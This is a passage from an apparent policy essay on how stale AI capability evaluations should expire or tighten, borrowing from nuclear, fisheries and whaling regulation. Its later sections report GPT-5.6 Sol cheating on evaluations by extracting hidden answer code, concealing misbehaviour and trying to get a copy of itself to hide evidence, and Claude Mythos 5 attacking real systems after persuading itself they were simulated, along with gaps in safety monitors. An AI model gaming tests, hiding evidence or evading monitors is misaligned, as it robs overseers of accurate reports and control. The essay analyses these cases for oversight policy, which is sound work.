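3. If the equipment fails the test, or the delay runs out first, the operator must immediately treat the requirement as not met.

The main reason for both provisions is that equipment will most likely pass any given test. A missed test is a gap in the evidence, and the NRC doesn't treat it as proof that a pump is broken. Shutting down a reactor in a hurry also carries risks.

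How well this reasoning transfers depends on the model. Under the formula used for Larch, the chance that the model line has crossed the threshold is 4% six months after the test and 10% after 7.5 months, which is 25% longer. If the developer discovered the missed test at that point and took another six months to run it, the chance would be 64%, and the model line would probably fail. For the fixed model, the chance is 0.2% at six months and 0.4% at 7.5 months, so a grace period adds very little risk. A developer could reasonably allow itself 25% extra time for a fixed model well below the threshold. For a model line, a week or two is safer, and anything longer needs evidence that the model would pass the test.

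### Anthropic's late evaluations

In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. It said the delay had allowed its teams to improve elicitation and that the risk was minimal. It also extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests.

Anthropic was right about the three-day delay. Nuclear operators would have had about three weeks of grace on a three-month interval. With Larch's numbers, the delay would raise the chance that the model line had passed the threshold from 0.21% to 0.24%. Extending the interval to six months would raise it to 4%, so the extension would add far more risk than the delay, unless it makes the tests much better.

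In the same account, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. But if such gaps meant that Larch's ability was one doubling higher than measured, the chance that it had crossed the threshold after three months would be 5.6% instead of 0.2%.

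As a rough comparison, the buffers calculated earlier were 4.1x for a test every three months and 5.6x for one every six months with half the random error. The longer interval is therefore better only if rushed tests would miss at least another factor of 1.4 in ability that careful ones would catch. Given the gaps Anthropic found, that is quite possible, but it didn't publish an estimate. Anthropic could also have kept a quick test every three months and added a thorough one every six months.

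Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the delay voluntarily, since outsiders would otherwise have had trouble discovering it. But it lengthened its interval because the tests were hard to finish on time, which is not evidence of how fast its models were changing. A laboratory using the staircase method lengthens an interval because the instrument has proved stable.

### Should permissions expire automatically?

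The best argument for automatic expiry is that it puts the burden of acting on the developer. Under a review date, an official or a worried employee has to notice that the developer is late and persuade someone to act. When a permission expires, the developer has to produce evidence or stop selling the model. The risk of losing a product's revenue will probably lead a company to hire enough testers, while a fine of $1 million may cost less than the tests.

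Expiry hurts customers, though, and some of them may be hospitals or security teams that can't replace a model quickly. The more people depend on a model, the less credible the threat of expiry becomes. Officials facing a deadline that nobody can meet tend to extend it, as often happens with European pesticide approvals. Developers may also rush the tests to keep the product available, which is the problem Anthropic wanted to avoid. If a developer has released a model's weights, expiry can stop it from hosting the model but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

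These objections matter less when the permission will probably end before its evidence is out of date. If Larch's developer accepts a 5% chance of an unnoticed threshold crossing, it can rely on the January test for about six months for the model line and about 15 months for the fixed model. If it accepts only a 1% chance, those periods shorten to about four months and ten months.

Automatic expiry seems justified for a model line. The developer is already training and releasing new versions, so it has the staff and opportunity to test them, and the risk rises steeply after the date passes. For a fixed model far below the threshold, a review date with good event triggers is usually enough, as long as missing the review has some consequence. For example, the developer could have to stop accepting new customers until it finishes the test. This penalty is more credible than withdrawing the model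 because it is less disruptive.

The developer withheld Larch's unattended function because it had never tested it. This restriction should have a review date but no expiry date. If the developer still hasn't tested the function by the review date, it should have to explain why, and the function should stay off.

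## Limits that tighten automatically as the data age

A developer could keep an old permission in force but keep tightening it until someone produces new evidence, rather than leave it unchanged or let it lapse. Managers of fisheries and whaling use rules of this kind because surveys at sea are expensive and often late.

### Pacific groundfish

The Pacific Fishery Management Council oversees fishing for groundfish, such as sole and rockfish, off the west coast of the United States. Scientists assess each stock (a population that managers treat as a unit) and estimate its overfishing limit, the catch above which fishing would count as overfishing. The estimate may be wrong, so the council allows a smaller catch:

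acceptable catch = overfishing limit × exp(σ·Φ⁻¹(P*))

P* is the chance of overfishing that the council will accept. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the function Φ used earlier, converts a probability to a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.45) is about −0.126. σ is the uncertainty of the estimate on a logarithmic scale. If σ is 0.5, there is roughly a two in three chance that the true limit is within a factor of 1.65 of the estimate.

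The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Scientific and Statistical Committee Report on New Methodology Informing Sigma Values* (2019) made σ depend on the age of the assessment. For the best-studied stocks, σ starts at 0.5 and rises each year by 7.5% of that starting value, or 0.0375. Suppose the overfishing limit stays at 1,000 tonnes and P* is 45%:

1. In year 1, σ·Φ⁻¹(P*) is 0.5 × −0.126, or −0.063. Since exp(−0.063) is 0.939, fishers may catch 939 tonnes, a cut of 6.1%.
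2. In year 5, σ is 0.65 and the cut is 7.8%.
3. In year 10, σ is 0.8375 and the cut is 10.0%, which leaves 900 tonnes.

A new assessment, or an update of the old one with recent data, returns the stock to year 1, but a "catch-only update", which adds only the latest catch figures, does not. Under a similar rule, Larch's developer would gain nothing by rereading and re-signing the January report.

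Before 2019, the council used a σ of 0.36 whatever the age of the assessment, which gave a cut of 4.4%. The only remedy for some old assessments was to move the stock to a less reliable category, which roughly doubled the cut at once. Since 2019, σ has grown with the age of the assessment, so the cut increases gradually.

Stocks with poorer data start with a larger cut. In the council's middle category, the cut rises from 11.8% to 19.0% over ten years. In the poorest category, it is 22.2% and doesn't grow, because scientists don't project those stocks' overfishing limits forward. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on catches in the North Atlantic, also applies a precautionary cut to poorly known stocks. Such a cut addresses how little scientists know about a stock rather than how old their knowledge is.

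The groundfish cuts are small mainly because the council tolerates a high chance of overfishing. The same formula gives very different results with a stricter P*:

| Accepted chance of overfishing | Cut in year 1 | Cut in year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 6.1% | 10.0% |
| 40% | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| 5% (the risk Larch's developer accepts) | 56% | 75% |

A 45% risk can be reasonable for fish, because lower catches later can usually make up for a year of modest overfishing. An AI developer that copied the 10% figure would also adopt that tolerance for risk.

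### Where the growth rate comes from

The idea of measuring σ by comparing assessments goes back to *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments* (Ralston et al., 2011). Across 17 species, the average uncertainty reported for final estimates of stock size was 18%, while the variation between different assessments of the same stock was 37%. The reported error of a single assessment was therefore only about half the variation between assessments. An AI developer that relies on the statistical error of one test could underestimate its uncertainty in the same way, because a different team with different tools might get a very different result.

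Privitera-Johnson and Punt (2019), in *Leveraging scientific uncertainty in fisheries management*, provided a new starting value for σ. The version the council's scientists preferred used two or three assessments of each species to forecast the overfishing limit one year ahead from each of 15 starting years. The spread between the forecasts gave a σ of 0.439, which the scientists scaled up to 0.50 because the analysis had left out some species.

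The yearly growth comes from a separate study, *Accounting for increased uncertainty in setting precautionary harvest limits from past assessments* (Wetzel and Hamel, 2019). Wetzel and Hamel took 21 assessment models and made a pessimistic version of each, in which the stock began with about two-thirds as much spawning capacity. They then projected both versions ten years ahead with the same catches. The same catch takes a larger share of a smaller stock, so the gap between the two versions usually widened. By year 10, the pessimistic version of the median stock had about half the spawning capacity of the main version. Uncertainty, measured as σ, had grown from 0.36 to 0.60, a factor of 1.67. Spread over nine years, that increase is close to 7.5% of the starting value a year.

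Species varied widely around the median. Uncertainty hardly grew for some rockfish but more than tripled for Dover sole. Wetzel and Hamel found no biological trait that predicted the growth across all species, so the council applies the same rate to every stock in its top two categories. The rule is probably too strict for some species and too lenient for others.

The rate may also be too low overall. Wetzel and Hamel cite unpredictable numbers of young fish as one reason old assessments become unreliable, but their projections assumed that these numbers would follow the expected curve every year. They also didn't test whether the growing cut prevents overfishing.

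### Whales and old surveys

Under the International Whaling Commission's Revised Management Procedure, a computer program calculates a catch limit from past catches and estimates of the whale population. The limit normally applies for six years and doesn't shrink during that time. If there is no recent approved estimate, a "phase-out rule" reduces the limit. As the name implies, the catch is meant to end if new estimates never come.

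Iceland's fin whales came under this rule in 2026. Scientists had surveyed the whales in 2024, but fog and ice prevented proper coverage of the main feeding grounds, and the responsible committees hadn't yet approved the results. The Marine and Freshwater Research Institute's *Fin whale Balaenoptera physalus* (2026) therefore applied a 20% cut and advised a limit of 150 whales for one year. The institute will update the advice once the committees approve the new estimate. The previous limit was 209, so the total reduction was 28%, only part of which came from the phase-out rule.

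The limit in the same advice also depends heavily on the choice of long-term target, which is unrelated to the age of the data. The limit is 150 whales if the target is to keep the stock at 60% of the number the environment can support, and 91 if the target is 72%.

Some catch advice for the same region had a short expiry date. In 2015, scientists at the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission (NAMMCO) advised that whalers could safely take 224 minke whales a year in Icelandic coastal waters. According to NAMMCO's *Report of SC intersessional meeting* (2017), this advice was valid for at most three years, partly because so much time had passed since the last estimate.

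American limits on marine mammal deaths used to expire when the data got too old, but now they tighten gradually. Officials calculate how many animals people can accidentally kill or otherwise remove from a stock without preventing it from reaching or keeping a healthy size, and they compare actual deaths with that limit. Until recently, if the population estimate was more than eight years old, they called the limit "undetermined" unless there was compelling evidence that the stock hadn't declined. The threat of losing the limit evidently didn't get the surveys done, because the NMFS's *Guidelines for Assessing Marine Mammal Stocks* (2016) reported that a growing number of stocks had estimates more than eight years old.

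*Guidelines for Preparing Stock Assessment Reports* (Bettridge 2023) sets out the current rule, which keeps old estimates in use but discounts them. Officials multiply three numbers: a cautious estimate of the population, half its maximum growth rate, and a recovery factor between 0.1 and 1. The true population has an 80% chance of exceeding the cautious estimate. If a survey finds 10,000 whales, with an uncertainty of 30%, the cautious estimate is about 7,800. With the default growth rate of 4% a year and a recovery factor of 0.5, the result is 7,800 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 78 whales a year.

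From the ninth year after the survey, officials adjust the estimate for possible changes since then. They start in the fifth year for stocks that already have a low recovery factor for another reason. One permitted method is to simulate many plausible growth rates and take the cautious estimate from the results. If the whales in the example may have grown or declined by about 3% a year, the number falls from 78 to 70 after ten years and to 57 after twenty.

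If officials eventually find no reliable basis for projecting the population, the number becomes undetermined again, which Bettridge stresses is not the same as zero. The limit then disappears when the evidence is weakest. An AI developer that borrows this method should decide in advance that a permission ends at that point.

| Rule | When tightening starts | How it tightens | If data never arrive |
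|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific groundfish | Year 2 | By about half a percentage point a year | Catches continue at a lower level |
| Whaling | When there is no recent approved estimate | 20% in Iceland's 2026 advice | Catches end |
| US marine mammals | Year 9, or year 5 for some stocks | As much as the simulated uncertainty requires | The number becomes undetermined |

The real change can be much larger than any of these cuts. Øien, Biuw and colleagues (2024), in *Previous, current and future monitoring and management of common minke whales*, report that the number of minke whales on the Icelandic continental shelf fell from 44,000 in 2001 to 10,000 in 2009. The whales had probably followed their food elsewhere. By 2009, the 2001 estimate was more than four times the new figure, and a 20% cut would still have left it about 3.5 times as high.

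### Testing the rules on imaginary whales

Whales live so long that it could take decades to find out whether a catch rule works, and failure could be disastrous. Scientists therefore test rules on computers first, a method that Punt et al. (2014) say the whaling commission has used extensively since the late 1980s. A test works roughly like this:

1. Create a simulated population whose true size is known.
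2. Generate survey results with realistic errors.
3. Let the rule set a catch limit from those results, and remove the catch from the population.
4. Repeat this for many simulated years and under many assumptions, including ones that are unfavourable to the rule.
5. Count how often the population falls below an agreed level.

The whaling procedure took eight years to develop. According to Hammond and Donovan (2024), its core was extensively tested against many kinds of uncertainty, including how whale populations change. The commission wanted stable catch limits, a low risk of depletion and the highest possible continuing catch. These aims conflict, and the trials showed scientists how much of one they gave up for another. Targets between 60% and 72% all gave acceptable results.

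Under the American rule's more precise standard, a stock of unknown status should have a 95% probability of reaching a healthy size and staying there. In the basic trials, with surveys every four years, the cautious estimate was enough to meet the standard. In another trial, with surveys only every eight years, halving the limit through the recovery factor was enough. This is why officials don't adjust most estimates before the ninth year. The rule has a large safety margin from the start, while the groundfish rule has a small one that grows.

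### Objections to the size and the cost

*How consistent is the advice from stock assessments?* examined in 2022 how large buffers need to be, and its summary states that there is "little empirical guidance" on the question. The Lenfest Ocean Program's *Buffers for Scientific Uncertainty in Stock Assessments* adds that a well-founded minimum buffer could give managers and fishers more certainty and might allow larger catches. A buffer that is larger than necessary reduces fishers' income without making the stock noticeably safer.

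Changes in the limit also burden people who have to plan around them. Privitera-Johnson and Punt (2025) note in *Testing strategies for incorporating new information in fisheries management* that new data can change catch limits dramatically, with undesirable social and economic effects. People can plan for a gradual cut more easily than a sudden one, but a new assessment can still reverse years of small cuts at once or show that much larger ones are necessary.

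The most serious complaint, from Øien and colleagues, is that Norway's whale surveys are no longer economically viable because whalers now take only 400 to 600 minke whales a year in the northeast Atlantic. Few experts can run the simulation trials, too. If Norway stopped its surveys, a phase-out rule would shut down the hunt even if the whales were thriving. A small AI company could face the same problem if a full evaluation cost more than it earned from its model.

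For a large company, the cut may be too small to have any effect. The groundfish cut grows by only four percentage points over nine years, and a fishery might well accept that rather than pay for an assessment. A limit also has no effect if nobody comes close to it. In 2023, Icelandic whalers took 24 fin whales out of a permitted 209, so a 20% cut would not have reduced the catch.

Managers can also tighten a limit case by case. In 2026, a joint American and Canadian committee set the limit for Pacific whiting below its default. According to the Federal Register (2026), one of the committee's four reasons was that the US government shutdown of 2025 had delayed the processing of survey and fish-age data. A committee can weigh several problems together, which a formula based on the age of the data can't do. But it has to agree on a cut every time, often under pressure from people who would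 lose money.

### A shrinking permission for Larch

An AI permission could shrink similarly, although this is an extrapolation from fisheries and the numbers below depend on the assumptions already made for Larch. The developer could reduce the number of customers, each customer's usage limit, or the tools the model can access.

Suppose the developer allows general access until there is a 5% chance that Larch has crossed its threshold. After that, it reduces the number of unvetted customers so that this number multiplied by the chance stays constant.

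| Months since the test | Unvetted customers allowed, model line | Unvetted customers allowed, fixed model |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 24% | 100% |
| 12 | 10% | 100% |
| 18 | 5% | 57% |
| 24 | 5% | 25% |

For the model line, the developer would have to remove 90% of these customers within a year, whereas the groundfish rule takes ten years to reach a 10% cut. The model line's schedule is so steep that it is hardly gentler than an expiry date. For the fixed model, the limit tightens gradually enough to be useful.

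The table also has a serious flaw, because it still lets 5% of unvetted customers use the model line after two years, when the line has almost certainly crossed the threshold. Cutting the number of customers helps only if misuse falls in proportion, and a single determined attacker among those who remain could cause most of the harm. Limits on use per customer have a similar weakness, unless the attack needs a lot of computing.

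Removing tools is more promising because it reduces what the model can do. Suppose the developer tests Larch in January both with and without the ability to run code, and finds that without this ability Larch can complete jobs only half as long. Turning off that tool adds one doubling to the margin. For the model line, the time until the risk reaches 5% then rises from about six months to nearly ten. The developer has to run both tests in January, because otherwise it won't know how much margin turning off the tool adds.

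A reasonable schedule for the model line might therefore be:

1. For the first six months, all customers have normal access.
2. After six months without a new evaluation, unvetted customers can no longer use Larch to run code.
3. After nine months, only vetted customers keep access.
4. After twelve months, the permission ends.

Customers would know in advance when the limits would tighten, and the developer would start losing revenue before anyone had to choose between a total shutdown and another extension. Only a new evaluation would restart the schedule.

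### Missing data for an AI rule

Fishery managers measure and limit roughly the same thing. They estimate the stock and set the catch in tonnes, so a 10% cut in the catch leaves a known amount of fish in the sea. Larch's developer measures the length of jobs but limits customers and tools, and nobody has measured how much a given restriction reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

Biology also limits how wrong an old estimate of a whale population can be, as long as the whales don't move. At the default maximum growth rate of 4% a year, a stock needs about 18 years to double. An AI model line's ability may double in four months, and no known law prevents faster growth. The groundfish formula covers only the growth in uncertainty, because scientists separately project how the stock will change. An AI rule also has to allow for expected growth, as the buffer formula does.

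Developers could start now by simulating thousands of models with different rates of progress, giving them imperfect tests, applying a schedule of restrictions and counting how often a dangerous model stays widely available. Even a rough simulation shows a weakness in the schedule for Larch. If ability doubles every 89 days instead of every four months, the risk reaches 13% by the time the first restriction takes effect. If the January test also missed one doubling of ability, the first restriction would have to start after about two months to keep the risk at 5%.

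## Other evidence in place of a fresh evaluation

Under Larch's schedule, only a new evaluation restores full access. But suppose the developer runs one in September and the result is a range from 11 hours to several hundred. That range doesn't settle whether Larch has reached its 16-hour threshold, so the developer has to decide whether other kinds of evidence can keep the permission in force.

### When a new test can't measure the model

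METR ran into this problem in 2026. On May 8, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart of time horizons, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person 8 hours or longer, even after METR more than doubled the number of such tasks in January. Its figures for how long tasks take people are also uncertain. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this might lower the strongest models' horizons by about 30%, and it couldn't rule out anything from 0% to 60%. A measured horizon of 20 hours could therefore mean 8, which is well below Larch's threshold.

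Cheating caused an even larger uncertainty when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software, and the result depended on how METR counted these attempts.

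| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. Repeating the test wouldn't help much, because more runs don't settle how to count the cheating.

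METR still concluded, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. It didn't believe that the model met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) goes further and says the model is also below the lower threshold, High. METR's conclusions are compatible with that claim but don't confirm it.

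A developer could treat any model it can't measure as dangerous. To keep a permission instead, it needs another kind of evidence.

### Monitoring of real use

Monitoring can reveal tools, tricks and intentions that testers never thought of. According to WDBO, an American radio station, Anthropic found that spyware vendors, state-sponsored propaganda groups and others misused its models between December 2025 and August 2026. Someone also asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful. A capability test can't show that people are seeking such help. But if a filter blocks the request, the developer still doesn't know how much the model could have helped.

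The value of monitoring as evidence also depends on how much use it covers. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, quotes the company's description of how it monitors its staff's use of its models. One monitor reads a 25% sample of the coding work in which a model might take a consequential action. Further filtering cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but it also discards most real cases of two kinds of problem. Researchers then review about 50 cases a week by hand.

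A lack of alarms from a safeguard is evidence of safety only if the safeguard was running. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the filters were off for those chats for eleven months. If a developer has released a model's weights, it also can't monitor the copies that people run on their own computers.

### Incident reports

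In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had attacked real organisations' systems during security tests. Unlike a capability test, which estimates what a model might do, an incident shows something it has done. An incident still needs investigation, because the cause may be a badly sealed test environment rather than a new ability. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Rep. Casar quotes the company's account of one case, in which Claude Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then convinced itself that they were simulated. This case is evidence about the model's judgement and hacking ability, and about the test set-up.

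Incidents can also stay hidden for a long time. According to the letter, Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

Public databases don't fill this gap. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) is an entry, with an AI-written summary, in an incident monitor that relies on news articles, so incidents that no journalist has heard of won't appear there. The article behind this entry was about a company's risk report, so a count of such entries partly measures press coverage.

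Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low", citing the summer's cybersecurity incidents. As thezvi notes, Anthropic thought its detailed arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. That was sensible, because much of the argument depended on Anthropic's ability to notice problems, and the incidents cast doubt on that ability.

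### Why a quiet period proves little

Statisticians have a simple rule for how much a lack of events can prove. If nothing happens in n independent trials, the true rate may still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The rule of three, as they call it, takes two steps to derive:

1. If the event has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. The highest rate that still gives a 5% chance of seeing none satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, p is about 3/n when p is small.

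Suppose Larch's developer reads 1,000 randomly chosen customer sessions and finds no serious misuse. The true rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean up to 6,000 cases a month if customers run 2 million sessions in that time. If reviewers recognise only half the cases they read, the limit doubles to 12,000.

Anthropic's incidents show how easily a sample can miss rare events. According to thezvi, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during evaluations, and three of these cases involved attacks on real websites. Someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen records would have had a 98% chance of missing all three. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would have had to read about 89,000.

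The rule of three makes a clean record nearly useless for ruling out catastrophes. The most lenient limit in the survey that Anderson-Samways and colleagues cited was one event in 10,000 years. A developer would need 30,000 years without an event to show from that record alone that its model meets the limit. Even 3/n is too optimistic if the trials aren't independent. A new jailbreak can affect thousands of sessions in the same week, and perhaps nobody has tried the worst attacks yet.

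One serious incident can outweigh all of this. By September, the chance that Larch's model line has passed its threshold is 13%. Suppose that a line past the threshold would have caused a noticeable incident by then 30% of the time, and that a line below it never would. The chance then rises to 100% if an incident has happened and falls to 9.5%, about where it stood three weeks earlier, if none has.

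A lack of visible problems can be a bad sign. METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and that OpenAI had reported the model trying to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught this fairly open misconduct, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse. METR might worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection.

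A developer can learn more from a lack of alerts if it attacks its own monitors and counts how many attacks they catch. Anthropic let a METR employee attack its monitors, and the employee found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those the company already knew about.

### Outside evaluations, forecasts and similar models

An outside evaluator has less incentive than the developer to find a model safe, but it faces the same measurement ceiling if it uses the same tasks. Outside evaluations also don't cover every model. METR warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models, and it had not published a time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 when it last updated its explanation.

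Outside review may also be only partly independent, or may not happen at all. OpenAI had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but it doesn't want the public to treat such an evaluation as formal oversight. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review for Anthropic's August report but didn't.

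Outside work can also be out of date when it appears. In May 2026, METR published its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's February risk report. METR notes that the review applies to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models but not to Claude Mythos Preview, which already existed.

A developer can forecast a model's capabilities before training it. In 2023, Anthropic planned to do this for each model, including how likely it was to reach the next safety level, but didn't treat the forecasts as commitments. A forecast can help a developer decide when to test and how much computing to budget for the tests, but it can't show that a particular model has departed from the trend. According to thezvi, Claude Mythos Preview was several months ahead of the trend Anthropic had extrapolated from earlier models. And when the best tests can't measure the strongest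 models, they add no reliable new points to the trend, so when METR used the trend for GPT-5.6 Sol, it was partly assuming that progress had continued as before.

Results from another model are better evidence when the two models are closely similar. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk step beyond GPT-5 partly because OpenAI had made no risk-critical changes to its architecture, training incentives or means of acting. The newer model's estimated time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. But the upper end of the interval around that estimate was 5 hours 50 minutes, about two and a half times the GPT-5 figure, so the similarity was uncertain.

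Anthropic's (2025) pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4 set conditions for covering later models. Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. So that its argument could apply to later models, Anthropic left out most of what it had learned from Opus 4 after release. A model's clean record in real use counts only for that model, but a serious incident is a good reason to examine closely related models too.

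### A developer's own research productivity

If AI can speed up AI research, a company that develops AI should see this in its own work. Google accepts evidence from its staff's own work only for machine-learning research, where it doesn't expect outsiders to try much harder than its staff do. Google's staff don't try to build biological weapons, so their work provides little evidence about misuse.

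Anthropic has relied on this kind of evidence more and more as its tests have reached their limits. In February 2026, it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had come close to the highest measurable score on most tasks in one set of research tests. In another set, the model scored 0.613, slightly too high for Anthropic to rule out that it was equivalent to an entry-level researcher, which required a score below 0.6. The company therefore asked 16 technical staff whether the model, with better tools, would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. None thought so. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Anthropic also tracked the pace of improvement and judged, with low confidence, that it was steady. It rated the risk from automated research "very low".

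METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". By the rule of three, even 16 genuine "no" answers from randomly chosen staff would be compatible with nearly a fifth of all staff answering "yes". METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

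METR nevertheless agreed with the rating. Its reasons included its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The lack of reports is weak evidence about work that a company would do privately.

The next judgement, on Claude Mythos Preview, depended on the difference between productivity and progress. A model meets Anthropic's threshold if it doubles the pace of AI progress or, as summarised by hugobowne in *Autonomy Threat Models*, can replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost. Anthropic argued that a roughly fourfold gain in productivity doesn't double the pace of progress, because extra work brings diminishing returns. It judged that the model hadn't met the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

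Bottlenecks can have a similar effect. Suppose a project takes 100 days, half spent on work that AI makes four times faster and half on waiting for experiments to run. With AI, the project takes 62.5 days, so it is only 1.6 times faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adopts. Bottlenecks are also why that figure doesn't settle the question.

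In its August report, Anthropic still held that the pace hadn't doubled, but was "less confident in this assessment", as SiliconANGLE quotes it. thezvi describes one reason for doubt, the results of CoBench, a test in which models diagnose the causes of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its researchers. The gain probably looks larger than it is, because Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve. On a broader index of ability, Model 2 was only about a month of progress ahead of Mythos 5.

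If Zinner's quotations are accurate, by November the company had drawn a stricter conclusion from evidence about its overall progress than from its assessment of its newest model.

Productivity data are a weak basis for keeping a permission in force, because they arrive only after staff have used a model for some time, and the danger from automated research begins with internal use. METR recommended that Anthropic look for earlier signs of acceleration. Anthropic also interprets its own data, and it may want to show investors fast progress while showing regulators that it is still below the threshold.

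### Events that should reopen a decision

A developer should reopen an old decision when an event contradicts one of the reasons for it, even if nobody has been harmed.

| Event | What it casts doubt on |
|---|---|
| The model, or a close relative, does something that tests suggested it couldn't do | The capability finding |
| A new tool or prompt gives much better results on the old test | The elicitation behind the finding |
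| Filters or monitors turn out to have been off | The safeguards, and any conclusion from a lack of alarms |
| Another developer discloses a failure in a similar set-up | The assumption that the same failure hasn't happened here |
| Evaluators find that the test can't measure models this strong | Any permission that relies on its score |
| The developer's own research speeds up sharply | The finding on automated AI research |

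In its August report, for example, Anthropic downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February, according to The Next Web, probably because it had learned about the missing filters. The correction came about six months later, but it gave readers a more accurate account of the risk the company had been running.

A developer can reopen a decision without withdrawing the model. Under Anthropic's 2023 rule, if a released model turned out to be under-tested, the company would take no new customers while it checked existing uses. If it found an emergency, it would quickly add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers, then investigate what had gone wrong and change its policy.

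Turning away new customers is a sufficient immediate response only while some of the safety buffer is left. Suppose a customer's new scaffold lets Larch complete a 6-hour job. Larch's developer can stop accepting new customers and retest, because the model is probably still below 16 hours. If Larch carries out a 20-hour attack on a real company, the buffer is gone, and an attacker may already be among the existing customers. The developer should then turn off the function involved for everyone until it has retested the model.

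The developer should also recheck any conclusions it drew from an apparent lack of incidents between the time an incident happened and the time it was discovered. Anthropic discovered its April incident in July, so it needed to recheck any such conclusions from May or June.

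## Keeping a restriction without proof of danger

Larch's September result left open whether the model has passed its 16-hour threshold. If the developer limits access anyway, its classification of Larch is precautionary. Anthropic and OpenAI have both made precautionary classifications of real models since 2025.

### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could keep a model under its ordinary protections, called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), only by making a case that the model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold. Staff had to identify the most likely routes to catastrophic harm and show with strong tests that the model lacked the necessary skills. They also had to show that attackers with realistic resources couldn't get useful results from it, and forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of tests. If the case failed, Anthropic would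 "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" and apply the stricter ASL-3 protections. Anthropic warned in a footnote that it might apply these protections for a substantial period to models that weren't demonstrably close to the threshold.

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model Anthropic released under ASL-3. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and use them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had this ability, but could no longer rule it out. The system card for Opus 4 and the smaller Sonnet 4 gives the results for biological weapons.

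| Test | Levels set for the test | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, score with the model relative to score without it | Up to 2.8x acceptable, 5x or more a significant added risk | 2.53x | 1.70x |
| First long virology task | Below 0.5 reassuring, above 0.8 alarming | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Second long virology task | Below 0.5 reassuring, above 0.8 alarming | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 alarming | 17 | 17 |
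| Evading the screening of DNA orders | One complete success alarming | None | None |

Opus 4 reached the alarming level in only one of these five tests. In the planning trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only basic internet resources averaged 25%, and people who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%. All of them made critical mistakes. The ratio between the two scores, 2.53, was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit of 2.8 to rule out the need for ASL-3.

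That was a reasonable reading of such a small trial. Both averages had a spread of 13 points. If that figure is a standard deviation and each group had nine people, there is roughly a 30% chance the true ratio was above 2.8 and almost no chance it was above 5.

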